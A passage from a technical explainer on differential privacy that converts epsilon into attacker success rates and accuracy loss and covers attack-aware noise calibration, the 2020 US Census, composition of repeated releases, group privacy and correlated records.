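| 1.0 | 4.4 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 39% | 0.33% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 59% | 1.3% |
| 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.9999 | 0.68 | 76% | 4.3% |

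The worst-case advantage in the fourth column is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. At ε = 10 it is still 68 points, so a large ε does not give strong protection even when the estimate uses the full curve.

Values of μ are also easier to compare than values of ε, which depend on the chosen δ. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) protects people slightly better than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

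### When a single μ is enough

DP-SGD draws a random batch of examples at each of its many steps, so its curve has no simple formula, and programs called accountants compute it numerically. Earlier researchers estimated μ with an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of steps grows without limit, so it could understate the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues instead take the numerical curve and find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it. This μ is a valid guarantee even if the Gaussian curve fits poorly.

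They measure the fit by how far the exact curve must shift, down and to the left, before the Gaussian curve is at least as private everywhere. If this distance is below 0.01, the Gaussian curve overstates the worst-case advantage by at most 2 percentage points. Their rule of thumb is that the fit is this close for DP-SGD when the noise multiplier (the noise relative to the clipping limit) is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. For the image classifier, the distance was 0.001 for the Gaussian curve and 0.217 for the single pair. The analysis assumes that each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability, so it may not cover training programs that form batches in another way.

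A Gaussian curve fits some algorithms badly, such as the coin-flip survey. It greatly exaggerates the risk at low false positive rates for an algorithm with only a pure ε guarantee. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero is not enough on its own to establish a finite μ, because the algorithm might publish a full record with probability δ. A reader therefore needs to know which algorithm produced a developer's pair to convert it into μ.

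### Choosing the noise from a tolerated attack

Developers usually pick ε, set the noise accordingly and then translate ε into an attack risk. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that skips ε. The developer states how successful an attack may be, and a program finds the least noise that keeps every attack within that limit. The program can use binary search because more noise always lowers the risk. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

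For one Gaussian release, the search reduces to a formula. If α* is the false positive rate of interest and β* the lowest acceptable false negative rate, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α*) − Φ⁻¹(β*)

Suppose the chatbot's developer decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of non-participants may correctly flag at most 20% of participants. Then μ is 1.645 − 0.842 = 0.80, and the count needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.25. The usual procedure would require e^ε × 5% to be at most 20%, which gives ε = 1.39. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that requires noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8.

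The lower noise gives people less protection. With the higher noise, the attacker would have caught only 10% of participants, a safety margin the developer had not asked for and would not have known about. Attack-aware calibration trades that margin for accuracy, and the ε the developer can publish rises from 1.39 to 3.4.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned to classify sentences by sentiment. At the same limit on attack success, the method gave up to 18.3 percentage points higher accuracy than the usual procedure. In simulations of DP-SGD, it reduced the required noise by up to half.

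The saving was larger, up to a factor of 3.5, when they limited only the membership advantage. They advise against this because advantage summarizes the curve in a single number, and two algorithms with the same advantage can differ greatly at low false positive rates. With a limit of 50 points, the usual procedure would set ε at about 1.1, and an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could catch at most 30% of participants. A limit on advantage alone would permit 60%, and would even permit an algorithm that publishes a person's record outright half the time. Gaussian noise behaves much better than that. But an attacker who can name a few participants with near certainty does more harm than one who is slightly better than chance about everyone, so it is safer to limit the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

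How low the false positive rate should be is an open question. Kulynych and colleagues used 1%, 5% and 10%, following conventions for statistical significance, and do not know whether such levels would satisfy data-protection law. If an attacker screens a million people, of whom 1,000 took part, with a 5% false positive rate and a 20% true positive rate, about 50,000 flags would be wrong and only 200 would be correct. A flag would then be weak evidence that someone took part. If half of the people screened took part, four flags in five would be correct at the same rates.

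In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) extended the method to synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real dataset. On Adult, a standard set of census records, they made the synthetic data 51% more useful at the same attack risk. They set the noise by membership advantage, a target that Kulynych and colleagues advise against. However, their generator has a Gaussian guarantee, which also limits attacks at low false positive rates.

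### One bound for three kinds of attack

Membership is often not the secret. In 2025 Kulynych and colleagues showed that the trade-off curve also limits attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out. An attacker singles someone out by writing a description that fits exactly one record, such as the only Colombian woman over 60 in the data who speaks Mandarin. For all three,

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

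where the baseline is again the success rate of the best blind guess.

This follows from comparing the same attack on two releases, one made with the target's record and one without it. The second release contains nothing that depends on the record, so the attack succeeds at most as often as the best blind guess. That success rate acts as a false positive rate, and f-DP limits the success rate on the first release just as it limits a true positive rate. The argument holds for each possible record, and also for the average over all of them because 1 − f is concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards.

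The last two columns of the table therefore also give success rates at baselines of 10% and 1 in 10,000. For the user who typed a four-digit code into the chatbot, a pure guarantee of ε = 8 allowed an attacker to guess the code up to 30% of the time. If the developer uses Gaussian noise with the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is 1.67 and the limit falls to 2%.

These limits are averages over everything the algorithm might publish. They improve on the per-output formulas partly by giving rare outputs little weight.

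A publisher who does not know the baseline can use the largest gap between 1 − f(α) and α. This gap equals the worst-case membership advantage, so it caps the gain from all three attacks.

Kulynych and colleagues compared their bound with an older one based on Rényi DP, another way of measuring the distance between an algorithm's outputs on neighbouring datasets. They again fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentiment and limited the gain from reconstruction attacks to 15 percentage points at any baseline. The new bound let them use about 20% less noise, which raised accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing between the two labels, to 70%. The improvement was much smaller for an image classifier with a 25-point limit, where accuracy rose from 65% to 68%.

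### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau published its 2020 data at eight geographic levels, from the whole country down to single blocks. Kulynych and colleagues examined the state-level release, which has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated how much it could improve an attacker's guess at the worst baseline, and three methods gave very different answers:

- more than 99 percentage points from the (ε, δ) pair
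- 73 points from an analysis based on Rényi DP
- 52 points from the trade-off curve.

All three are consistent with one Gaussian curve at μ = 1.41, the value at which 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 equals 0.52. In the notation of zero-concentrated DP, a form of Rényi DP that the standard analysis of the Census uses, such noise has ρ = μ²/2 = 1. The usual conversion from ρ gives ε = 10.6 at this δ. The older reconstruction bound is

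success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/baseline) − √ρ)²)

With ρ = 1, its largest gain over the baseline is 73 points. All three calculations use the same noise and differ only in the precision of the analysis.

Even 52 points is a lot, because an attacker who would guess correctly 24% of the time without the release could reach 76% with it. The 52-point figure also covers only one of the eight levels, although the same person counts towards all of them. Gomez and colleagues calculate μ = 2.70 for the Bureau's algorithm as a whole, which raises the worst-case gain to 82 points.

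Kulynych and colleagues also report that the state-level release gives an attacker a gain of less than 0.001 percentage points in inferring a disease status with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. That figure is wrong if 1 in 10,000 is the baseline. The curve at μ = 1.41 gives a success rate of up to Φ(1.41 − 3.72) = 1.06%, which is a gain of about 1 percentage point, roughly a thousand times the reported value. A table by Gomez and colleagues supports this recalculation, listing success rates of 0.68% at μ = 1.25 and 1.32% at μ = 1.5.

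A gain close to zero would be correct if the baseline were an attacker who always answers "healthy". That answer is right for 99.99% of people, and the release almost never gives a good reason to change it. But average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to people who are ill. An attacker willing to wrongly label one in 10,000 healthy people as ill could correctly identify up to 1.06% of the people who are ill.

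### Success that does not come from the release

In 2022, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes introduced reconstruction robustness, a limit on the probability that an attacker recovers a record to within a chosen error. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit can mislead in two ways.

Reconstruction robustness counts success that has nothing to do with the release. In one demonstration, an attack predicted a person's race or ethnicity from their other attributes, using a model trained on public records. The attack never used the protected output, yet it scored 0.81 on a set of census records and 0.73 on Texas hospital records, which reconstruction robustness would treat as serious leakage. The choice of error tolerance can have the same effect. If the secret is a number of weekly working hours from 0 to 100 and the tolerance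 is 100 hours, every guess counts as a success and the measured risk is 1, however much noise the publisher adds.

The measure also leaves out what the attacker knows about the particular target. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues trained a model with DP-SGD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and gave the attacker 999 of them and eight candidates for the remaining one. The existing bound held when the attacker had no other information about the target. When the attacker also knew which digit the image showed, or already had the image, the success rate exceeded the bound.

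Their alternative, reconstruction advantage, is a difference between two success rates:

reconstruction advantage = Pr[success | the target's record is in the data] − Pr[success | another person's record is in its place]

The attacker has the same knowledge of the target in both cases, and the replacement comes from the same population. Whatever the attacker could have inferred without the target's participation cancels out, and the prediction attack scores 0 on both datasets. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that

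reconstruction advantage ≤ V·(1 − κ)

where V is the worst-case membership advantage under replace-one and κ is the probability that two records drawn at random are identical. The bound holds whatever the attacker knows about the target. A tighter bound is available if the publisher can specify that knowledge.

The bound in the digit experiment, which has the same form as Kulynych and colleagues' 1 − f(baseline), failed because its baseline of one in eight was too low. If the attacker knows that the image shows a 7 and only two of the candidates are 7s, a blind guess succeeds half the time, and the formula is valid with that baseline. In Kulynych and colleagues' approach, anything the attacker knows about the target belongs in the strong adversary's prior. They also subtract the baseline from the success rate, so the measured risk excludes what the attacker could have predicted anyway, as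 long as the baseline accounts for it. A publisher who uses the frequency of the most common ethnicity as the baseline, when the attacker knows the target's surname and address, will still count some prediction as leakage.

When the attacker knows nothing specific about the target, the two approaches require almost the same noise. One of Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' examples has ten equally likely records, 100 steps of DP-SGD on the full dataset and a tolerated advantage of 10 percentage points. The guarantees for the steps add up to μ = 10/σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' bound requires a σ of 22, and Kulynych and colleagues' bound, with the 10% baseline subtracted, requires 22.7. If the publisher cannot say what the attacker knows, the general bound on reconstruction advantage requires 36.

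Reconstruction advantage is easier to measure in an experiment, because the researcher runs the same attack twice and doesn't need to find the best possible blind guess. But both measures average over targets, so they can hide a risk to a small group. For the disease with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, two random people have the same status 99.98% of the time. The factor 1 − κ is then 0.0002, so the reconstruction advantage is close to zero even if a release exposes some of the people who are ill.

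### Baselines that make a release look safe

Because the bound depends on the baseline, a publisher can report a low risk by choosing a low baseline, without adding any noise. Under the Gaussian curve at μ = 1.41, the attacker's possible gain is 1 percentage point at a baseline of 1 in 10,000, 17 points at 1% and 36 points at 5%. A publisher could truthfully report the 1-point gain even if the most likely attackers start from a 5% baseline.

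Choosing the noise level for a low baseline is as risky as choosing ε for one. Limiting the gain to 10 percentage points at a baseline of 1 in 10,000 permits μ = 2.44, but keeping it below 10 points at every baseline requires μ = 0.25, which means adding nearly ten times as much noise to a count.

Kulynych and colleagues warn that an unrealistically low baseline could turn their method into "privacy theater". They distinguish a "marketer", who has no particular target and guesses from population prevalence, from a "journalist", who first looks up a chosen person in public sources. For public releases of models, they recommend the worst-case figure, which requires no assumption about what the attacker knows. Standard accounting software can compute it as the value of δ at ε = 0.

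## Converting epsilon into accuracy loss and choosing a value

The noise that limits what an adversary can learn also makes the published figure less accurate for everyone else. With Laplace noise, a publisher can calculate this loss of accuracy from ε before releasing the figure.

Ignoring its sign, a Laplace draw follows an exponential distribution whose mean is the noise scale, so

expected absolute error = sensitivity/ε

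The chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−t·ε/sensitivity). Setting this chance to β and solving for t gives the error that the noise exceeds with probability β:

t = sensitivity × ln(1/β)/ε

For β = 5%, ln(1/β) is 3.0, so one release in twenty is off by more than three times the average error. The chatbot developer's antidepressant count has an average error of 2 at ε = 0.5, so one release in twenty would be off by more than 6. *Differential Privacy: An Estimation Theory-Based Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2015) also sets ε by choosing a confidence interval and a confidence level.

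Neither formula contains the count itself, so a small count gets as much noise as a large one. An error of 2 users is 0.5% of a count of 412 but 67% of a count of 3. Near and Darais warn that DP noise that hardly affects the figures for a majority can ruin those for a small minority.

A cap on the guessing advantage A limits how large ε can be, and ε determines the error. When A is small, ε is about 4A, so the expected error of a simple count is about 1/(4A). Halving the advantage therefore doubles the error. The table covers a count with sensitivity 1 and the worst baseline.

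| Cap on A | Largest ε | Expected error | Error exceeded in 5% of releases | Smallest count within 10% of the truth in 95% of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 25 | 75 | 749 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 37 |
| 0.40 | 1.69 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 18 |

### Measuring error in per cent

For a true count c and a published figure x, the absolute percentage error is |c − x|/c. Its mean over a table is a common summary, but one small count can dominate it. If a table has 100 entries, of which 99 are exact and one is a count of 1 published as 11, that entry's error is 1,000% and the table's mean error is 10%.

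The symmetric version averages |c − x|/(c + x) instead, which can't exceed 100% if the published figures are positive. Some definitions divide by the average of c and x rather than their sum, which doubles the result, so a reader has to check which definition a paper uses.

### From guessing advantage to error

Elkoumy and colleagues use these measures to connect guessing advantage with accuracy for one kind of release, the directly-follows graph. An organisation's event log records which steps each case, such as a patient or a loan application, went through and when. The graph has a node for each step, and an arrow from one step to another if the second ever directly followed the first. The number on an arrow shows how often that happened, or how long it took.

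In the hospital example, 11 patients start with treatment A. Five go on to B, three to C and one to D, and two leave. If the hospital allows a guessing advantage of 0.4, the release can, in the worst case, raise an attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 30% to 70%. This gives an ε of 1.695 and an average error of 0.59 in each count. For the arrow from A to C, which has a count of 3, the expected error is about 20%. Elkoumy and colleagues report 13.5% because they drew the noise once and got 0.41. They also report a mean error of 13% for the graph's eight arrows, where the expected value is 19%. Almost two fifths of that 19% comes from the arrow from A to D, which has a count of 1 and an expected error of 59%.

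The lone patient who went from A to D has less protection than the cap suggests. Elkoumy and colleagues add noise to the numbers but do not add or remove arrows, so an adversary who knows that nobody else took this route can tell that the patient did from the arrow's existence. To keep the guarantee, the hospital would have to publish a noisy count for every possible arrow, including those nobody took, or for a list of arrows chosen without looking at the data. The cap also covers only a single passage along one arrow, and most patients make several. *Mine Me but Don't Single Me Out* (Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas, 2021) extends the approach to whole event logs and to attackers who want to learn the first or last steps of someone's treatment.

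Times are harder to protect than counts. The three patients who went from A to C took 1, 6 and 15 hours. If a guess within 1.5 hours counts as correct, the baseline is one in three, and the same cap of 0.4 gives an ε of 0.114 per hour. If the hospital publishes the longest time, the expected error is 8.8 hours, or 59%. The expected error for the total or average time is 40%, and it shrinks as more patients take the route. The error in the longest time doesn't shrink, because one patient can determine that time however many others there are.

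### From error to guessing advantage

The second procedure starts from the largest tolerable percentage error, r. For a count c, Elkoumy and colleagues require the error to stay within r in 95% of releases, which gives

ε = ln(1/0.05)/(r·c)

At r = 30%, the count of 3 needs ε = 3.33, which allows a guessing advantage of 0.68. The count of 1 needs an ε of about 10, which raises the guessing advantage to about 0.986. The count of 11, for patients who start with treatment A, needs only ε = 0.91, which allows a guessing advantage of 0.22. Elkoumy and colleagues take the highest value on any arrow as the risk of the whole graph, so one patient's unusual route makes the graph look almost unprotected.

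Keeping the error within 30% in 95% of releases means an average error of only 10%. If the hospital would accept an average error of 30%, it can divide ε by three, which lowers A for the count of 3 from 0.68 to 0.27. Before concluding that accuracy requires giving up too much privacy, a publisher should therefore decide whether its accuracy target applies to the average error or to nearly every release.

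The procedure is also flawed because it calculates ε from the true count. If the hospital publishes the 30% limit and an ε of 3.33, a reader can solve the formula for c and get exactly 3. Keeping ε secret doesn't fix this, because the spread of the noise still depends on the count it should hide. The hospital could instead choose in advance the smallest count it needs to report accurately, and calculate one ε from that. De Fondeville recommends planning for accuracy as if nobody had collected the data yet, using public information and cautious assumptions. If the plan needs another quantity, such as the size of the dataset, the publisher can use a small part of the privacy budget to estimate it.

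### Thirteen real event logs

Elkoumy and colleagues tried both procedures on 13 public logs from fields such as finance, government and healthcare, with between 20 and 251,734 cases. For most of the logs, capping guessing advantage at 10 percentage points was compatible with a symmetric error of about 20%. By their definition, a figure with a 20% error is either 50% too high or a third too low. That may be accurate enough to find the main routes through a process, but not to compare two routes of similar size.

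The results depended heavily on how much the cases resembled each other. In a log of credit applications, all 10,035 cases went through the same steps, so even a cap of 1 point, which means an average error of 25, hardly matters for counts of that size. The results were poor at this cap for two logs, one from a hospital and one from the 2015 edition of a process-mining competition. The hospital's 1,143 cases took 981 different routes, and the competition log's 1,199 cases took 1,170. When nearly every case is unique, many arrows have counts far below 25.

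Noise left the counts from a log of 150,370 traffic fines fairly accurate but made the times inaccurate. The noise added to the times has to be large enough to hide the longest case, which took 12 years, although the average case took 11 months.

In a log of sepsis patients, with errors limited to 20%, half of the arrows had a guessing advantage of 0.3 or less, but a few came close to 1. Elkoumy and colleagues suggest leaving out the riskiest arrows, and write that removing a tenth of the arrows would bring the maximum below 0.08. This cannot hold at the 20% error limit, because about half of the arrows are at 0.3 or more. A publisher who leaves out rare arrows should select them by their noisy counts, because omitting an arrow for its low true count reveals that the count is low.

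### Putting a price on the risk

A cap on guessing advantage doesn't reflect what a correct guess would cost the person. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, whose economic method dates from 2014, express the harm in money. Let E be the harm that someone expects from a study even if they stay out of it. Taking part can multiply that by at most e^ε, so a fair payment for taking part is (e^ε − 1)·E. With N participants and a budget of B, the analyst needs

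(e^ε − 1)·E·N ≤ B

A second condition sets the accuracy, and any ε that meets both is acceptable.

In the paper's main example, an analyst has $30,000 and wants to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Smokers fear a $1,274 rise in their insurance premium and think there is a 20% chance that the insurer will find out they smoke even if they don't take part. Their expected loss without taking part, E, is therefore $255, and no combination of ε and the number of participants, N, meets both the budget and the accuracy target. For people who fear that someone will publish their film ratings, E is 25 cents, and a study of 20,000 of them at ε = 0.0083 costs about $40 in total.

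Hsu and colleagues estimate that a study without noise would need at least 115 people. It would cost $575 because each participant would face a 1 in 500 chance of losing $2,500. They conclude that privacy can save money, but their model includes only payments for privacy risk. If each participant also received one dollar for their time, the private study would cost about $20,000 and the study without noise would cost $690.

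In another example, Hsu and colleagues find no acceptable ε, but only because their bound on sampling error is too loose. A university has records on 1,000 students and wants to estimate a proportion to within 5 points. It allows an expected harm of at most $10 per student, which limits ε to 0.59. Under their bound, the study would fail even without privacy noise. The usual formula gives a sampling error of about 3.1 points for 1,000 students, and the privacy noise exceeds 0.5 points in only one release in twenty, so the study is feasible.

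The economic method works best at small ε. At ε = 10, a study using it would pay each smoker $5.6 million for the risk of a $1,274 premium rise. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the harm should be capped and that nobody has a rigorous way to estimate E.

### Whether the conclusion survives

Many readers want a figure to answer a question, such as whether a treatment works, and noise matters to them only if it changes the answer. De Fondeville therefore measures accuracy by statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. When a publisher adds Gaussian noise to an average, the noise variance adds to the sampling variance. With n people, the sampling variance shrinks as 1/n and the noise variance as 1/n², so in a large study the noise adds less variance than sampling does.

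In de Fondeville's example, the values lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the true effect is 0.2. To lose no more than 1% of the test's power, the publisher needs a μ of at least 7.9 with 15 people, 0.28 with 100 and 0.048 with 500. At those minimums, an attacker's worst-case gains are almost 100, 11 and 2 percentage points. The μ values fit a test at the 1% significance level, although the text gives 5%.

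The result for 15 people depends on a strict target. If the analyst instead wants 80% power at the 5% level, a common standard in health research, a μ of 1.4 is enough. The attacker's gain is then at most 51 points, which is still large.

### When no epsilon meets both targets

De Fondeville distinguishes two ways to choose ε. A privacy-first publisher sets the acceptable risk and then checks whether the result is still useful, while a utility-first publisher sets the necessary accuracy and then decides whether the benefit justifies the risk. Starting from accuracy can lead to very large values. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) describes an early US Census Bureau project that set ε from graphs of privacy loss against accuracy and arrived at a value far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned.

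It is safer to write down both limits before choosing ε. The cap on A gives the largest acceptable ε, and the accuracy target gives the smallest useful one. If a range of values meets both limits, the publisher should take the smallest, because a larger ε would weaken privacy for accuracy that nobody needs.

Suppose the chatbot's developer caps the guessing advantage A at 10 points and wants topic counts within 5% of the truth in 95% of releases. The cap allows an ε of up to 0.40. A topic with about 400 users needs an ε of 0.15, which keeps A below 4 points. A topic with 20 users would need an ε of 3.0, so no ε meets both targets. A topic needs at least 150 users to meet both.

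The simplest remedy is for the developer to merge rare topics into broader categories until each is likely to have at least 150 users, judging by public statistics or an earlier noisy release rather than the true counts. Readers will then no longer see the rare topics separately.

More data also helps, because at a fixed ε, doubling a count halves its relative error. The extra data should come from new people, though, since more records from the same people can raise the sensitivity.

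Publishing fewer statistics leaves more of the budget for each one. If every user can count towards three topics, the noise triples and a topic needs 448 users instead of 150 to meet the target, so even the antidepressant count of 412 is too small. Counting each user under one main topic avoids this. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a fixed total budget, where each additional answer makes every answer noisier.

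The Crohn's disease study, with 1,095 participants, is an extreme case. At the ε of 0.347 that Pathiraja and Reiter arrived at for it, a single count would be off by about 3 people. If the holder divided the same budget equally among 1,000 counts, each would be off by about 2,900, more than the number of participants. The holder could instead give more of the budget to the most important figures, but *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms* (2026) notes that the best split depends on the data, and that testing splits on the real data would use up a lot of budget.

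If none of this is enough, the publisher can withhold the figure or give it to fewer people. De Fondeville gives the example of detailed counts of viral disease, which may be too risky to publish but acceptable to share with the local authorities that need them to set policy.

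## Adding up several releases about the same people

Suppose the chatbot's developer counts the users who have asked about antidepressants and publishes the count ten times, each time with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Anna's acquaintance can average the ten figures, and the errors partly cancel out. Each figure alone can multiply the acquaintance's odds that Anna asked by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because the noise draws are independent, these factors multiply, so the ten figures together can multiply the odds by at most e^5, or about 148, which means the ten releases have a combined ε of 5.

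Under a rule called basic composition, the ε values of separate releases add up, and so do the δ values. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues note that the rule also covers adaptive releases, where an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Each release needs its own independent noise. If the developer publishes one count with Anna and one without her, and adds the same random draw to both, anyone can subtract one from the other and get her exact answer. Repeating a noisy figure that is already public uses no more of the privacy budget, because it counts as post-processing. A developer who expects many requests for the same count should therefore store the first noisy answer and reuse it.

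### Add the epsilons, not the advantages

At ε = 0.5, the worst-case guessing advantage A is 0.124. Ten times that is 1.24, which is impossible, since no probability can rise by more than 1. The developer has to add the ε values first and then convert the total, which gives A = tanh(5/4) = 0.848. For two releases with worst-case advantages A₁ and A₂, this works out as

A = (A₁ + A₂)/(1 + A₁A₂)

Elkoumy and colleagues write that the risk of publishing both a count graph and a time graph is the sum of the two risks. That is true of ε but not of guessing advantage. Two releases that each allow an advantage of 0.4 about the same fact allow a combined advantage of 0.69, not 0.8.

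Summing the worst-case advantages of several releases overstates the total, which is safe, but summing their advantages at a fixed baseline can greatly understate it. If an adversary starts at 1 in 10,000, one release at ε = 1 adds at most 0.017 percentage points. Ten such releases can add 69 points, not the 0.17 given by the sum, because the adversary begins each one with what it learned from the earlier ones. After nine releases it may be at 45%, and the tenth alone can add another 24 points.

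Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give a composition rule for membership advantage. If each of T releases has a worst-case advantage of V, the advantage from all of them together is at most 1 − (1 − V)^T. For ten releases at ε = 0.5, this bound is 0.94, slightly tighter than the 0.987 that follows from a total ε of 5. Both bounds are loose. If the ten releases are answers to the coin-flip survey, with the coin weighted to give ε = 0.5, the true advantage is 0.56. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues recommend combining the full guarantees first and calculating the advantage from the result.

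### Tighter totals

Basic composition assumes that every release shifts the odds in the same direction. In the coin-flip survey at ε = 0.5, a respondent tells the truth 62% of the time, and all ten answers are truthful in fewer than 1% of cases. The most common result is six truthful answers and four false ones, which raises the odds of the true answer by a factor of 2.7, compared with 148 when all ten are truthful.

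Advanced composition takes advantage of this cancellation in exchange for a small δ. For k releases with a pure guarantee of ε each, the standard formula for the total is

ε_total = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1)

The first term grows with the square root of the number of releases, so the formula helps most when there are many releases with a small ε. For a few releases with a larger ε, it gives a higher total than simple addition. The developer can use whichever total is lower.

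Numerical methods are more precise. As Ganev and colleagues describe, a program calculates the distribution of each release's privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between two neighbouring datasets. The losses of independent releases add up, so the program convolves their distributions to get the distribution of the total loss. This gives δ for every ε, and therefore the whole trade-off curve. The table applies all three methods to the coin-flip survey.

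| Releases | ε of each | Basic total | Advanced total at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Numerical total at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

For Gaussian noise there is an exact rule that needs no program:

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

For T equal releases this is μ√T. Averaging T equally noisy copies of a count divides the standard deviation of the noise by √T, which makes 411 and 412 easier to tell apart by the same factor. If the developer publishes the antidepressant count ten times with a standard deviation of 2, μ rises from 0.5 to 1.58 and the worst-case membership advantage rises from 20 to 57 points. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the total ε is about 7.5, whereas adding the ten separate values of ε would give 20. Weekly releases for a year would raise μ to 3.6 and the advantage to 93 points. To keep μ at 0.5 for the whole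 year, the developer would need a standard deviation of 14.4 every week.

According to Ganev and colleagues, the numerical method is valid if the developer fixes the number of releases and their budgets in advance. If the developer instead looks at the spring figures before deciding how much noise to add in summer, the numerical total can be too low, but the Gaussian rule still holds.

### One person with several records

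Composition covers repeated releases that use the same record, and a separate rule called group privacy applies when one release uses many records. If Anna supplied k conversations, removing them one at a time turns the data with her into the data without her. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a conversation-level guarantee of ε gives her a guarantee of kε.

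The slack δ grows much faster. Ten records at ε = 1 multiply it by about 12,800, which turns a δ of 10⁻⁵ into 0.13. With Gaussian noise, μ becomes kμ if all k records fall into the same count, but only √k·μ if each falls into a different one.

The process-mining method has a weakness when group privacy is considered. Elkoumy and colleagues want to hide whether a person took part in a particular pair of consecutive steps, but their cap covers only one occurrence of a pair. They also use the highest advantage on any single arrow as the advantage for the whole graph.

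Laud and Pankova show that the total ε is the largest of the individual values if a change in the data can affect only one of the outputs, and the sum of the values if it can affect all of them. A single occurrence lies on one arrow, so the maximum applies. A patient usually lies on several arrows, so the values add.

In the paper's hospital example, patient P1 goes through treatments A, B, C and D. Counting arrival and departure, P1 contributes to five of the eight arrows. A cap of 0.4 on guessing advantage corresponds to an ε of 1.695. At that setting, P1's total ε is 8.5 and the worst-case guessing advantage is 0.97. For a patient with ten occurrences, the total ε is 16.95 and the guessing advantage is about 0.9996.

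Ten occurrences per patient are common. The sepsis log that Elkoumy and colleagues tested has 14 or 15 events per case on average. Even under a cap of 10 percentage points per occurrence, a patient with 13 step pairs could face a guessing advantage of 86 points. To enforce the cap of 0.4 for whole patients, the hospital could keep at most ten occurrences per patient and use an ε of 0.17 for each count. This would raise the average error per count from 0.59 to 5.9.

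The published guarantee still applies to a single step. An adversary who already knows nine of a patient's ten steps can gain at most 40 points in guessing whether the tenth took place.

### When records depend on each other

The DP inequality holds for any data, but converting ε into guessing advantage requires assuming either that the adversary knows all the other records or that those records are independent of the target's. If neither is true, what a release reveals about other people also reveals something about the target.

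*Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2025) repeats an extreme example from earlier work. Bob's medical record contains a sensitive value, say from 1 to 10. The database contains 10,000 cancer patients if Bob's value is 1, 20,000 if it is 2, and so on. The hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has an average error of 10. An attacker divides the published figure by 10,000 and rounds the result to get Bob's value. An attacker who started with a one in ten chance of guessing the value gains 90 percentage points, although the worst-case A at ε = 0.1 is 2.5 points.

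A strong adversary would gain nothing here, because they could already infer Bob's value from the other records. So a bound that holds against a strong adversary doesn't always hold against someone who knows less. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (2019) points out that the common belief that it does is true only if the records are independent.

Whether Bob has lost any privacy depends on the measure. The count would still have given him away if the hospital had deleted his record, so by the standard of DP he has lost almost no privacy. Pathiraja and Reiter's comparison of participants with non-participants leads to the same answer. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes several papers that say DP assumes independent records. It instead treats DP as a causal property, concerned with the effect of one record on the output, and on that reading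 DP doesn't require independence. But if the hospital promised its patients a limit on guessing advantage, it has broken that promise to Bob.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes the strong-adversary assumption as one way to count only what comes from the individual's record. But this assumption leaves out the inference that Bob would worry about.

Saeidian and colleagues also prove a general result about leakage, which they measure by how much a release can improve an attacker's best guess about anything in a record. A pure guarantee of ε is equivalent to a limit of ε on this leakage when records are independent, but when records are correlated, some algorithms with a pure guarantee leak almost as much as publishing a record outright. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

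In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) consider an extreme theoretical case for trained models, in which all n training records are identical. The bound on the likelihood ratio then grows from e^ε to e^(nε). They stress that this is not a flaw in DP, which is defined to limit the effect of one record, not of n records together.

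They also trained small neural networks with DP on real data and attacked them with existing methods that don't deliberately exploit dependencies. In one experiment, they sorted census records into two clusters, trained on one and used the other as non-members. The attacks did much better than when the records were mixed randomly, and such dependencies could lead to perfect membership inference. Some of this success probably comes from detecting the group rather than the person, so the attack might also flag a similar person whose record was never used. That is still harmful if belonging to the group is the secret, as it is for patients of an HIV clinic.

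Most real dependencies are weaker than these. Suppose a household of four catches the same infection, so that either all of them ask the chatbot about it or none do. Whether Anna was infected then changes the count by 4 instead of 1. For an adversary who knows about the household, the relevant ε rises from 0.5 to 2, and the worst-case A rises from 0.12 to 0.46. A publisher that can name the groups and limit their size can use group privacy to set ε for the whole group.

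### When people choose their own epsilon

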